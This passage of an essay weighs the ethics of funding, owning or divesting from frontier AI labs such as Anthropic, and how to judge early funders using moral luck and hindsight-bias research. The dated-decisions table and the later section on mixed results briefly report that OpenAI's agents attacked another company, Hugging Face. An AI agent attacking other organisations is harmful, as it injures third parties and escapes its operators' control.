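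Most of Anthropic's staff can't act on this advice yet. Manifund's 2025 *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested that an outside donor pay an employee's chosen charity immediately in exchange for the employee's financial interest in their shares, but Anthropic wasn't very interested. Employees who must wait until May could instead sign binding pledges of fixed sums to named safety groups, which could start hiring before the money arrives.

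## Selling AI shares or refusing to buy them

Some people think it is wrong to own any part of a frontier AI lab. Divestment means selling a company's shares, or refusing to buy them, for moral reasons. A donor who sells Anthropic shares to fund safety work sooner is not divesting in this sense, because the donor does not object to owning them. The term covers three acts with quite different effects: turning down a private funding round, selling listed shares, and campaigning for institutions such as universities and pension funds to sell theirs.

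### Who loses the money

Turning down a private round can keep money from a lab, because the lab itself is selling the shares. Wei Dai declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round. Refusing works only if nobody else buys the shares instead. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, argue that refusing to fund a profitable project changes little, because plenty of other investors will fund it. Their argument fits Anthropic much better in 2026 than in 2021, when few venture firms seem to have been interested. Refusing to buy new shares in a listing or a lab's newly issued bonds works the same way as refusing a private round.

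Selling listed shares takes no cash from the company, but Berk and van Binsbergen see two ways the sale could still affect it. The new owner might push the company to behave better, but this is unlikely, since people who sell for moral reasons probably care more about its behavior than the buyers do. The sale might also raise the company's cost of capital, which is the return it has to offer investors.

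People who campaign for institutions to sell their shares mostly hope to change what the public and governments think of an industry, so a campaign could succeed even if other investors bought every share at the same price.

### A very small rise in the cost of capital

When a group of investors sells a company's shares, the price has to fall a little before others will want to hold more of them. The lower price gives buyers a higher return from the same future profits. If the company later raises money, it must offer new investors that higher return too, so some of its projects stop being worth the cost.

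Berk and van Binsbergen, finance professors at Stanford and Wharton, calculate the size of this effect from three inputs: the share of investors' wealth that avoids the targeted companies, which they put at less than 2 percent of the US stock market; the proportion of companies targeted, about a quarter; and how closely the targeted companies' shares move with the rest of the market. That correlation is very high, so ordinary investors need only a tiny discount to hold more of the targeted shares in place of others.

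With those inputs, divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. On $1 billion of funding, that is $44,000 a year. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that investors who avoid the targeted companies would need to hold more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices hardly moved when companies entered or left the FTSE USA 4 Good Index, which the world's largest social index fund tracks.

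Even a small fall in price may not last. Halstead, in *Is impact investing impactful?*, thinks that prices probably recover within about six months, though he adds that there must be a tipping point, since an industry with no investors could not survive. Davies and Van Wesep (2015), in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, expect the effect to fade because, if divestment does lower a price, investors who stay earn better returns than those who left and so control more of the money over time. Davies and Van Wesep also show that under standard pay schemes, a divestment campaign can reward executives for doing more harm.

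### Christiano's case for selling a little

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, reached a conclusion more favorable to divestment. In *Analyzing divestment* (2019), he agreed that its total effect is small but pointed out that its cost can be even smaller. He explained this more simply to Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*.

An investor with a sensible mix of shares loses almost nothing by holding slightly less of one company. The loss comes from being less diversified, and it grows with the square of the amount sold, so selling ten times as much makes the loss a hundred times as large. The effect on the company grows only in proportion to the amount sold, so the first few dollars of divestment achieve much more relative to the investor's loss than the last few do.

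Christiano thought the usual objection to selling, that indifferent investors will buy whatever the worried ones sell, was much weaker than it sounds. Buying those shares makes the indifferent investors' portfolios riskier. Someone who already owns as much of an oil company as they want will take more only at a discount, because more of their savings would then depend on oil. If the company's shares rise and fall closely with the rest of the market, the buyer needs almost no discount and the sale has almost no effect. The seller also gives up almost nothing in that case, so the ratio of benefit to cost stays the same.

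Christiano suggested that an investor might even short a harmful company, which means borrowing its shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. He also liked the idea of pairing two similar companies, such as two poultry producers with different standards of animal welfare. An investor who owns the better one and shorts the worse one has little exposure to chicken prices, and makes it slightly cheaper for the better company to raise money and slightly more expensive for the worse one. The equivalent for AI would be to own the most careful lab and short the most careless, but people who worry about AI disagree sharply about which labs those are.

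### An example with Anthropic's shares

The standard textbook model of investors who dislike risk gives a formula for the extra return that a company must offer when some people refuse to own it:

extra return = A × w × v × f ÷ (1 − f)

Here A measures how much investors dislike risk, w is the company's share of the whole market, v is the variance of the price movements that other shares can't cancel out, and f is the fraction of investors' wealth held by those who refuse to own the shares.

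Suppose A is 3, Anthropic makes up 2 percent of the market, and its price typically moves by 40 percent a year for reasons specific to the company, so v is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If investors with 2 percent of all wealth refuse to own Anthropic, its required return rises by about 0.02 percentage points. That is more than four times Berk and van Binsbergen's figure, because one volatile company is harder to replace in a portfolio than a quarter of the stock market.

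Suppose also that each extra percentage point of required return cuts the share price by 25 percent. The price then falls by 0.5 percent. If Anthropic later sells $100 billion of new shares, it raises about $490 million less. The people who refuse to own the stock would otherwise have held about $30 billion of it, so each $1,000 of stock they refuse to own reduces what Anthropic raises by about $16.

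For someone with savings of $100,000, of which $2,000 is in Anthropic, the same assumptions give these results:

| Amount sold | Less money for Anthropic | Yearly cost to the seller in added risk |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1.60 | 2.4 cents |
| $1,000 | $16 | $2.40 |
| $2,000 | $32 | $9.60 |

Selling $100 of shares costs an investor about 1.5 cents a year for each dollar kept from Anthropic, while selling an entire holding costs about 30 cents per dollar. Christiano and his critics can both be right, since he is describing the investor's cost per dollar withheld and they are describing the total effect on Anthropic's funding. Even refusing to buy $30 billion of stock has little effect on the finances of a company whose public offering raised $93.5 billion.

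The result depends most on how much new stock the company sells and how long the price stays down. A commenter in *Ethical AI investments?*, an online discussion among people worried about AI, made a similar estimate for Microsoft and found an effect about a tenth as large. Microsoft buys back more shares than it issues, so a lower share price saves it money on stock, and the commenter counted only the effect on its borrowing costs. He guessed that selling $300,000 of shares would lower the price by one cent for one month, which would cost Microsoft about $5,000 in interest. If a tenth of Microsoft's spending went to AI, the sale would reduce its AI spending by $500. The estimate is crude, as he said, but he chose most of his guesses to overstate the effect.

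Anthropic depends on outside money more than Microsoft does. But it has enough cash for its commitments over the next year, and if Halstead is right that prices recover within six months, a sale in December 2026 may no longer have any effect when the company next needs investors. A lower price would still make its shares less attractive as pay. Where the proceeds go also matters, because someone who sells Anthropic shares and buys a technology fund moves part of the money to the owners of rival labs.

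*Socially Responsible Divestment* (2024) compares never buying a harmful company's shares with buying them once it has taken a corrective action. Complete refusal deprives the company of capital, while a conditional promise to buy lets it grow but gives it a reason to reform. The conditional promise seems better for a large fund that thinks labs could be made safer, provided outsiders can check the condition, such as giving an independent body the power to delay a release. It would do little for an investor who believes that no frontier lab can be safe, because such an investor wants to prevent the labs from growing.

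### Stigma

*Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that most divestment campaigners hope to make an industry disreputable rather than bankrupt it, so that customers leave, skilled people avoid working there and governments find it easier to regulate. The chapter applies this argument to risks that could kill a large part of humanity, including advanced AI. Its writers are sympathetic to the method, and one of them, Ellen Quigley, helped persuade the University of Cambridge to give up its fossil fuel investments.

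The fossil fuel campaign is the largest example. At Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, students occupied the administration building for 32 days in 2015 to demand that the college sell its shares. By 2022, 1,508 institutions with assets of $40 trillion had made some kind of divestment pledge. The $40 trillion overstates the scale of the pledges, because it counts everything those institutions own, and many of them promised only to avoid coal or the 200 companies with the largest reserves. Kemp and colleagues accept that the campaign has done little financial harm to the companies. They cite a study by Bergman, which found that the campaign's direct effects were small but that it had significantly changed public debate.

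Other divestment campaigns have a similar record. Tobacco companies remain profitable after four decades of pressure, but many governments now tax cigarettes heavily and restrict advertising, which Kemp and colleagues credit partly to campaigns aimed at investors. Such campaigns also accompanied the treaties that banned landmines and cluster munitions. In the 1980s, student protests over apartheid helped drive IBM, Ford and General Motors out of South Africa. It is hard to say how much divestment contributed in any of these cases. Governments would have had strong medical reasons to tax cigarettes anyway, for example. In *Why Divest?*, Carlson, Fisher and Lazrak (2023) accept that divestment has little effect on the cost of capital, so they too look for its purpose in politics and information.

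Stigma might work faster on AI companies than on oil companies, because labs depend on a few thousand people who could easily find other jobs. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, after employees objected. Kemp and colleagues also cite an estimate that a $5 million contract to make napalm during the Vietnam War cost Dow Chemical billions of dollars in lost reputation, recruits and customers. If a university's decision to sell AI shares made its computer science graduates less willing to work at a frontier lab, that could matter far more than a tiny change in the share price.

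A campaign also needs a story that people can follow. Kemp and colleagues think a campaign works best when it has a recognisable villain, a better company or industry to invest in, a good organisation and real influence over the target. They scored several global risks against these conditions.

| Risk | Campaign in 2024 | Clear villain | Good alternative | Investors' influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
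| Climate change | Yes | High | High | High |
| Nuclear war | Yes | High | Low | Medium |
| Advanced AI | No | Mixed | Mixed | Medium |

The scores are the writers' own judgements, but the contrast with climate change is fair. An investor who sells oil shares can buy into wind farms, which clearly replace some oil. A frontier lab has no equally obvious replacement. People who fear AI also disagree about who is most to blame, since some think Anthropic is the worst offender and others think it is the best hope. But the campaign against nuclear weapons shows that a good alternative isn't essential. It has persuaded large pension funds to exclude the manufacturers, even though investors have no profitable substitute to buy.

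Max Tegmark's appeal to buyers of Anthropic's shares and the MisAnthropic Statement came close to starting such a campaign against AI in November 2026. Both came at the one time when refusing to buy would have kept money from the company directly. They did not stop a record sale, but they should be judged like the fossil fuel campaign, by whether laws or recruitment change over several years. A campaign on AI would face well-funded opposition, because some of the industry's investors are already spending heavily to elect politicians who favour light regulation.

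### Selling or staying to vote

An investor who sells their shares gives up any say in what the company does. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compare leaving a harmful company with staying to change it. They find that voting produces the best result for society if most investors care even slightly about other people, while selling and boycotting do so only if everyone cares a lot. If most investors are entirely selfish, leaving works better than voting, though neither usually produces the best result.

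Voting works so well in their model because doing the right thing costs a small shareholder very little. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $1 billion and spare other people $3 billion of harm. A woman who owns one millionth of the company would lose $1,000 if the measure passed, while society would have a net gain of $2 billion. Even if she cared 100,000 times as much about her own money as about a stranger's, she would value that gain at $20,000 and vote for the measure. If she sells instead, someone who cares less will probably buy her shares.

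This argument works only if shareholders can win a vote and agree on what the harm is. At Anthropic they can't win one, because the founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote. Selling Anthropic shares therefore gives up almost no influence, which removes the main argument for keeping them. Microsoft, which owns 27 percent of OpenAI, has ordinary voting shares, so an investor might reasonably sell Anthropic shares and keep Microsoft shares in order to vote. Oliver Hart, one of the three economists who developed the model, signed the MisAnthropic Statement.

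Owners without useful votes still have some options. Kemp and colleagues describe activists who buy a single share to speak at a company's annual meeting, and shareholders who sue mainly to draw attention to a dangerous decision. Investors can also ask governments for stricter rules. At the 2018 climate summit in Katowice, 420 investors managing more than $32 trillion called for tougher policies on emissions. If a group of Anthropic's owners publicly asked for a law to slow every lab, they would be hard to dismiss as enemies of the industry, and the founders couldn't use their control of the company to stop them.

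Kemp and colleagues would continue with such methods only while they have a reasonable chance of working. An investor should ask whether the company can change, whether it is willing to, how long activists have been trying, and how exposed it is to pressure. An arms manufacturer can give up nuclear weapons and still make other weapons, but an oil company can hardly give up oil. A frontier lab is more like the oil company if the objection is to building frontier AI at all, and more like the arms manufacturer if the objection is to releasing models in a hurry. So investors who want labs to be more careful have a reason to keep their shares and argue, while those who want labs to stop have little to gain from keeping them.

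### Holding shares in what one opposes

Mission hedging, the opposite of divestment, means owning shares that gain value when a problem grows, so that more money is available to fight it. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran modelled this choice for charitable foundations in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* She concluded that a foundation should sometimes own more of a company it objects to than an ordinary investor would, because the shares pay best when its grants are most needed.

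For example, suppose a foundation that funds AI safety thinks fast and slow progress equally likely. A broad fund would give it $150 million to spend in either case. AI shares would give it $250 million if progress is fast and $50 million if it is slow, which is also $150 million on average. If each dollar does three times as much good when progress is fast, the AI shares allow the foundation to do a third more good on average:

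- Broad fund: 0.5 × 150 × 3 + 0.5 × 150 × 1 = 300
- AI shares: 0.5 × 250 × 3 + 0.5 × 50 × 1 = 400

This argument is weaker for AI because progress may be so fast that the profits arrive after the important decisions. A dollar may then do less good in the fast future than in the slow one. If it does half as much, the broad fund scores 112.5 and the AI shares score 87.5, so the hedge does harm. Tallinn conceded as much about his own investments. Timing is less of a problem for a climate charity, because damage from warming builds up over decades and money that arrives late can still prevent some of it.

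The shares might also fail to pay off, either because a rival lab wins or because competition makes powerful AI so cheap that customers keep most of the benefit. Also holding shares in chip makers and cloud companies reduces the first risk but not the second.

Berk and van Binsbergen's result strengthens the case for mission hedging. If selling a company's listed shares hardly hurts it, owning them hardly helps it, so a foundation can hold them without doing much of the damage it exists to prevent. One participant in the discussion of *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* still preferred hedging to divestment after reading Christiano's analysis. This argument doesn't apply to buying new shares from a lab that is short of money. It also doesn't account for stigma, since a safety foundation with a large stake in a lab would find it awkward to tell others to sell.

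### Universities and funds that own everything

People who own AI shares only through an index fund, which buys every company on a list, can lose more to higher fees by switching funds than they lose from reduced diversification. Christiano and his interviewer compared a fund that charged about 0.07 percent a year with one that charged 0.1 percent. The difference is about $26 a year on savings of $100,000, compared with $9.60 for selling all the Anthropic shares in the example above. Christiano would rather keep the cheaper fund and put a small share of one's savings, perhaps 0.1 or 1 percent, into another fund that shorts the harmful companies. He admitted that somebody would first have to create such a fund.

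Institutions have a harder decision, because they invest on behalf of others. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026), in *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment*, want universities to promise never to divest and to invest only on the basis of risk and return. They accept that the law allows divestment under narrow conditions, but argue against it on practical grounds. Such a promise would appeal to trustees who face a new demand every few years, over oil, weapons or AI, because they would not have to take an official position on each. But it would also commit a university to owning a company whatever that company did.

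Kemp and colleagues answer that many legal scholars think trustees may divest, and that it usually costs little. One study found that portfolios without fossil fuels performed about as well as those with them from 1927 to 2016. Another found that leaving out any one of nine large sectors of the US market made no significant difference over three decades. Trustees should be careful about applying these findings to AI, because studies of many decades average out booms and slumps. A fund that avoided AI companies in recent years could have missed much of the market's growth, though avoiding them at the right time could also spare a fund from a crash.

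A very large fund has a selfish reason to care about the dangers of advanced AI. Under what Kemp and colleagues call universal ownership theory, an investor who owns part of nearly every company loses money when one of them damages the others. A pension fund can protect itself against the failure of a single lab by owning its competitors, but no choice of shares protects it against a catastrophe that destroys the whole economy. Selling one company's shares leaves that danger in place, so the theory gives such funds a better reason to press labs and governments for caution than to sell. An index fund manager's votes therefore matter more than its choice of companies, at least where the shares carry votes.

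### Clean hands

Some people want to sell their AI shares even if it changes nothing. *Ethical AI investments?* began with someone who had sold shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta after watching an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The seller did not expect to affect AI development, but wrote, "I don't want to invest in the end of humanity."

One participant replied that this confuses being connected to a problem with causing it. Buying a computer probably helps Nvidia more than owning its shares does, because Nvidia receives some of the money. Another answered that blaming a bystander is different from blaming someone who contributes a little. Several thought the amounts were too small to matter, and someone objected that a single vote for Hitler would not have changed an election either. That comparison counters the claim that small contributions never matter, but it doesn't show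 that owning a listed share is a contribution.

A better version of the argument is that it is wrong to choose to profit from acts that might destroy humanity. One participant held this view despite seeing little practical reason to sell, and thought that adding up consequences fails to capture why it is wrong. Most people have a similar reaction to someone who bets on a stranger's death, even if the bet can't affect the stranger's health. Owning AI shares is less ghoulish, since the owner gains if the technology works and loses everything if it kills everyone, but the owner still gains from a gamble with other people's lives.

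Institutions also have a reason to keep their investments consistent with what they stand for. The climate activist Bill McKibben complained that universities were paying for education with investments that would leave graduates without much of a planet to use it on. A university that teaches its students about the dangers of AI while funding itself from an AI lab's growth is open to the same charge. So is a safety foundation that holds AI shares as a hedge, though it can answer that it will spend the profit on reducing the danger.

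If owning shares in an AI lab is wrong, selling them doesn't fully clear an investor of blame, because the seller helps the buyer do the same wrong. This objection to selling is weaker if owning the shares is wrong only for someone who knows that the lab does harm, since the buyer may honestly believe that it makes the world safer.

The market price of a lab's shares includes the profits that investors expect the lab to make, so a seller collects a share of those profits early, from the buyer. Someone who bought Anthropic shares in the listing and sold them at a profit within days made that money because other investors expected the lab to succeed. A person who sells because they believe it is wrong to profit from the race should also give the profit away.

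## Judging early funders once the results are known

Anyone deciding in 2026 whether to sell AI shares knows far more about the race than its first funders did when they invested or donated. Much of the criticism of those funders relies on this later knowledge. To judge them fairly, we have to decide whether results they couldn't foresee should count against them, and find a way to keep those results from distorting our view of what they knew.

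### Moral luck

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he will blame himself only slightly, though he was just as careless and had no control over whether a child appeared. Most of us think people are to blame only for what they control, yet we blame them more when things turn out badly. This conflict is the problem of moral luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), Bernard Williams introduced the phrase and expected it to sound like a contradiction in terms.

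Funders, like the driver, can have bad luck in how things turn out. Suppose OpenAI had closed in 2019 with little to show except programs that played video games. Open Philanthropy would have made the same grant on the same evidence, but hardly anyone would now accuse it of speeding up a race.

People are also subject to luck in the choices they face. Nagel imagines a man who left Germany for Argentina in 1930 and lived harmlessly, but who might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. Tallinn could invest in Anthropic because he had a fortune and an invitation. Another programmer worried about AI might have said yes just as readily, but he had no money or invitation, so he has no investment to defend.

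Nagel suggests that in cases of carelessness, our overall blame roughly equals the person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result. A faultless funder would then deserve no blame however badly things went, but a slightly careless one could deserve a lot if the result were serious enough. When someone instead takes a risk for a good cause, the result can decide whether we praise or condemn them. The Decembrists, Russian officers who led a revolt against the tsar in 1825, would be heroes if they had won. They lost, and Nagel holds them partly responsible for the terrible punishment of the troops who followed them.

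A safety-motivated funder is more like the Decembrists than the driver, because the funder deliberately takes a risk in the hope of preventing something worse. But Nagel adds that some acts are so bad or so risky that no result can justify them. People who think nobody may gamble with human extinction would count funding a frontier lab as such an act.

### Do results change how much blame someone deserves?

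Many philosophers think that results should not change how much blame a person deserves. Michael Zimmerman separates what people are responsible for from how blameworthy they are. In his view, a murderer is responsible for a death and a would-be murderer whose bullet misses is not, but both are equally to blame. David Enoch compares moral judgement to judging a basketball coach who must choose a player for the last shot. We can assess her choice by the chances she knew about, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch thinks this assessment is also a better guide to her future decisions than one result is, which matters when deciding whether to trust a funder's next grant.

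This view affects the argument from replaceability because whether another investor was waiting is often a matter of luck, like whether the assassins' victim was frail enough to die from one bullet or needed two. Matt Talbert argues that we shouldn't need a theory of causation to judge how blameworthy the assassins are. If he is right, a funder's blame depends on what it had reason to believe about other investors, rather than on whether they existed. This fits less easily with Lepora and Goodin's account, which treats the size of a contribution as relevant to blame.

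Michael Moore thinks results affect blame. We resent people more when they cause harm, and feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. The law often fits this view, since American courts usually punish murder more severely than attempted murder. But anyone who holds it still has to explain how much blame a bad result should add. It is hard to believe that an early DeepMind investor's blame would double if an AI accident killed two thousand people instead of one thousand.

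On a third view, results change what people owe and how they should feel, but not how blameworthy they are. Williams describes a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame him, but we expect him to feel something that a bystander wouldn't, and perhaps to want to help the family. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret. Susan Wolf thinks there is a virtue, similar to generosity, in taking responsibility for more than one is strictly to blame for. Critics object that we also judge a driver more harshly when somebody dies.

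That objection correctly describes our reactions but doesn't show that they are fair. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found that people who compare harmless and harmful versions of the same case tend to judge both agents equally blameworthy. People who see only one version blame the agent more if it ends in harm, almost entirely because they then assume he was more negligent.

The third position is the most useful for judging funders. It explains why Tallinn should do more about the race than a stranger with equal wealth, even if his investments were reasonable when he made them. It also bases his blame on what he knew and chose. Luck in circumstances remains a problem, because Zimmerman would hold the uninvited programmer just as blameworthy as Tallinn if the programmer would have made the same investment. Nobody can identify all such people, but critics who never had to decide whether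 to invest should remember that they might have done so too.

### Three sets of experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account, each with a different one of these outcomes added as the true one, and then made the same estimates.

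In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. In one group, students who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57 percent, while those who didn't know the result put it at 34 percent. Students also reinterpreted the evidence. Those who thought the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution from early defeats.

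Hindsight bias, this tendency to overrate how predictable a known result was, is hard to suppress. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the result, the gap shrank only to 9.2 points. Memory doesn't help much either. He and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Afterwards, when people believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

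FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 study and two failures. The successful attempt had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Other researchers have found hindsight bias in surgeons, nurses and voters, so the failures cast more doubt on its size than on its existence.

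Even people who know the correct odds can judge a decision by its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told 20 students about a man with heart disease whose doctor recommended an operation that kills 8 percent of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the doctor's decision 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. When the researchers asked eight of the students whether results ought to count, seven said no, but those seven had given better ratings to decisions that turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that results affected the ratings.

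Baron and Hershey found a similar effect for opportunities people turned down. In one case, a man takes a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid off. Wei Dai's refusal to invest in Anthropic may seem foolish for the same reason. The rise in the share price shows that he gave up a fortune, but it doesn't show that his moral reasons were bad.

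The third experiment most closely resembles judging a funder. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave 76 Stanford students half an hour of recorded evidence about a city with a new drawbridge. Paying someone to watch the bridge in winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million, so the precaution was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent. Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing before any flood. The rest heard it as a trial after the city had decided against the precaution and a flood had damaged a bakery.

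| Students' task | Students | Said the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before any flood | 25 | 24% |
| Judge the city after a flood | 26 | 57.7% |
| Judge the city after a flood, with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 56.0% |

Most students in the trials therefore called the decision negligent, even though three quarters of the students at the hearing would have made it. The judge's warning barely helped. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people in more successful experiments had to state reasons why things might have turned out differently, not just imagine them. Their participants were students judging alone, and a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame, so the percentages might not hold for a real jury.

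### Judging by dated evidence

These findings suggest a method for judging a funder:

1. Fix the date of the decision. A funder that pays in instalments makes several decisions, unless a contract binds it to continue.
2. List what the funder had written and been told by that date, along with anything it could easily have found out. Include evidence that was reassuring at the time, and leave out later recollections where documents exist.
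3. Write down several ways in which things could have gone from there, then ask what a careful funder would have done about them.
4. Only then look at the results, and use them mainly to decide what the funder now owes.

A funder can be careful without predicting exactly what will happen. In the drawbridge case, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average. Suppose Open Philanthropy valued its OpenAI board seat at $30 million, and lawyers would have charged $100,000 to negotiate a right to name the next director. That right would have been worth paying for if it raised the chance of keeping the seat's benefits by more than 1 in 300.

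Results can still be useful evidence about a decision if the funder kept its reasons private. Baron and Hershey explain that a bad result may suggest the decision-maker knew the risk was high, especially if they have a motive to mislead us. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticizes courts for deciding haphazardly when to consider such evidence. Published reasons are a better basis for judging a funder than results are, but a funder that kept its reasons secret has less right to complain if we infer some of what it knew from what happened.

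### Four dates

| Decision | What the funder could know | What it could still plead |
|---|---|---|
| Backing DeepMind in 2010 | An argument that superhuman AI would be dangerous, which few investors had heard | Human-level AI seemed decades away, and there was no race between frontier labs |
| Open Philanthropy's grant in 2017 | Scott Alexander's essay on racing; Google's silence about its ethics board | Nobody knew how to build a profitable general AI model |
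| Anthropic's first round in 2021 | GPT-3's abilities; OpenAI's commercial turn and its deal with Microsoft | Demand for chatbots was unproven, and a new lab might stay behind the frontier |
| Buying Anthropic's new shares in 2026 | The prospectus's warnings; an open race; the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face | Experts disagree about the size of the risk and whether Anthropic reduces it |

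An ordinary investor in 2010 would have had an almost complete excuse, but Peter Thiel knew the argument about superhuman AI. A careful investor with that knowledge would have asked what DeepMind planned to do if it succeeded, and what would happen to its safety promises if a larger company bought it. But even a careful investor could hardly have predicted OpenAI, since the sale that prompted it was four years away.

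By 2017 a worried funder could foresee that a second strong lab might make the first one hurry, and that an informal promise of oversight might have no effect. Open Philanthropy therefore had good reason to ask for firmer terms, even if the grant was a reasonable gamble. Hoffman's objection came just after the grant, so it should affect how we judge Open Philanthropy's conduct over the next three years, but not the original decision.

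Anthropic's first investors had also seen OpenAI turn commercial, which gave them even more reason to get promises in writing. Dai refused on similar evidence, so people could have seen the moral objection at the time, though that doesn't prove that every reasonable person would have refused. The 21 venture firms that reportedly turned Anthropic down don't deserve credit for moral foresight either, since they seem to have doubted that it would make money.

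The prospectus warned the buyers of 2026, so their only excuse is that they misjudged whether Anthropic makes the world safer. But a careful buyer would have compared Anthropic's safety promises with its record of keeping them, which was easy to look up.

### Two opposite mistakes

Once an outcome is known, it is easy to find someone who predicted it. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, studied the American failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor. She wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", but that beforehand it has conflicting meanings. A fair critic of early funders must therefore look at the warnings that proved wrong as well as those that now seem right.

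A warning can also be partly right. Hoffman foresaw that OpenAI might provoke a race, but he thought its research probably wouldn't come close to superintelligence. A funder who had trusted him completely in 2017 would have worried about the race but too little about the technology. A warning deserves more weight if it explained how the harm would happen, if the funder had good reason to trust its source, and if acting on it would have required little sacrifice. Alexander's essay explained how a shrinking lead could make a careful lab hurry, so citing it against OpenAI's donors is fairer than citing a general fear of robots.

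Funders can still be responsible for outcomes that were broadly foreseeable, even if nobody predicted the details. A homeowner who leaves a fire unattended is to blame for the damage even if he didn't know which curtain would catch fire. No funder in 2017 could have known how quickly ChatGPT would become popular, but it was easy to foresee that a lab short of money would look for investors, and that investors would want a return.

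Uncertainty can be a reason to take precautions. Wohlstetter concluded that since nothing can provide certainty, "our plans must work without it". A funder would therefore choose terms that would still help if its forecast were wrong, such as paying in stages or keeping a way to speak publicly. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who find the past unsurprising may be badly surprised by the future. A critic who thinks the AI race was obvious in 2010 may be too confident of seeing the next danger coming.

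### The final result is still unknown

The results so far are mixed. AI has solved famous mathematical problems, and OpenAI's agents have attacked another company. People may honour AI's early funders as visionaries if it later cures common diseases without a disaster, but the same payments will look unforgivable if it causes a catastrophe. It is too early to praise or blame funders for the outcome, though we can already judge whether they asked sensible questions before paying.

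A good outcome would be only weak evidence that the funders were careful. Suppose an observer thinks two accounts are equally likely. In one, safety-minded funders made the labs more careful, and the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent. In the other, they mostly sped up the race, and the chance is 10 percent. If no catastrophe happens, the observer should raise the probability of the first account only from 50 to about 51 percent, because catastrophe was unlikely in both.

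Judging by results would also favour the funders unfairly. They could be praised if AI turned out well, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame them. This is a strong reason to judge them by the risks they took.

### What a funder should do as evidence arrives

New evidence can't make an old decision more blameworthy, but it changes what the funder should do next. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it couldn't have known how Google would respond to ChatGPT. By the time Microsoft announced another $10 billion in January 2023, newspapers had reported Google's "code red", so we should judge that investment with those reports in mind. We should also judge Moskovitz's silence after Claude 3 Opus by what he had learned from that release.

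A funder's duties also depend on what influence it still has. Before paying, it can investigate and negotiate. Between payments, it can ask why the lab has broken a promise and withhold money it hasn't yet committed. Once the lab no longer needs the money, the funder can still use any votes it has, warn people who trusted its endorsement and help repair any damage. Reassuring evidence can reduce these duties. For example, if a lab repeatedly delays valuable models because of safety concerns, its funders have less reason to demand new protections.

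Funders can make themselves easier to judge by writing down their expectations before they pay. Someone planning to invest in 2027 could record how likely they think a catastrophe is, what they expect the lab to do and which events would make them stop funding it. They could publish the document or give a dated copy to someone independent. If one of those events then happened, the investor couldn't easily claim that it had never seemed important, and critics couldn't claim that the investor should have foreseen everything else.
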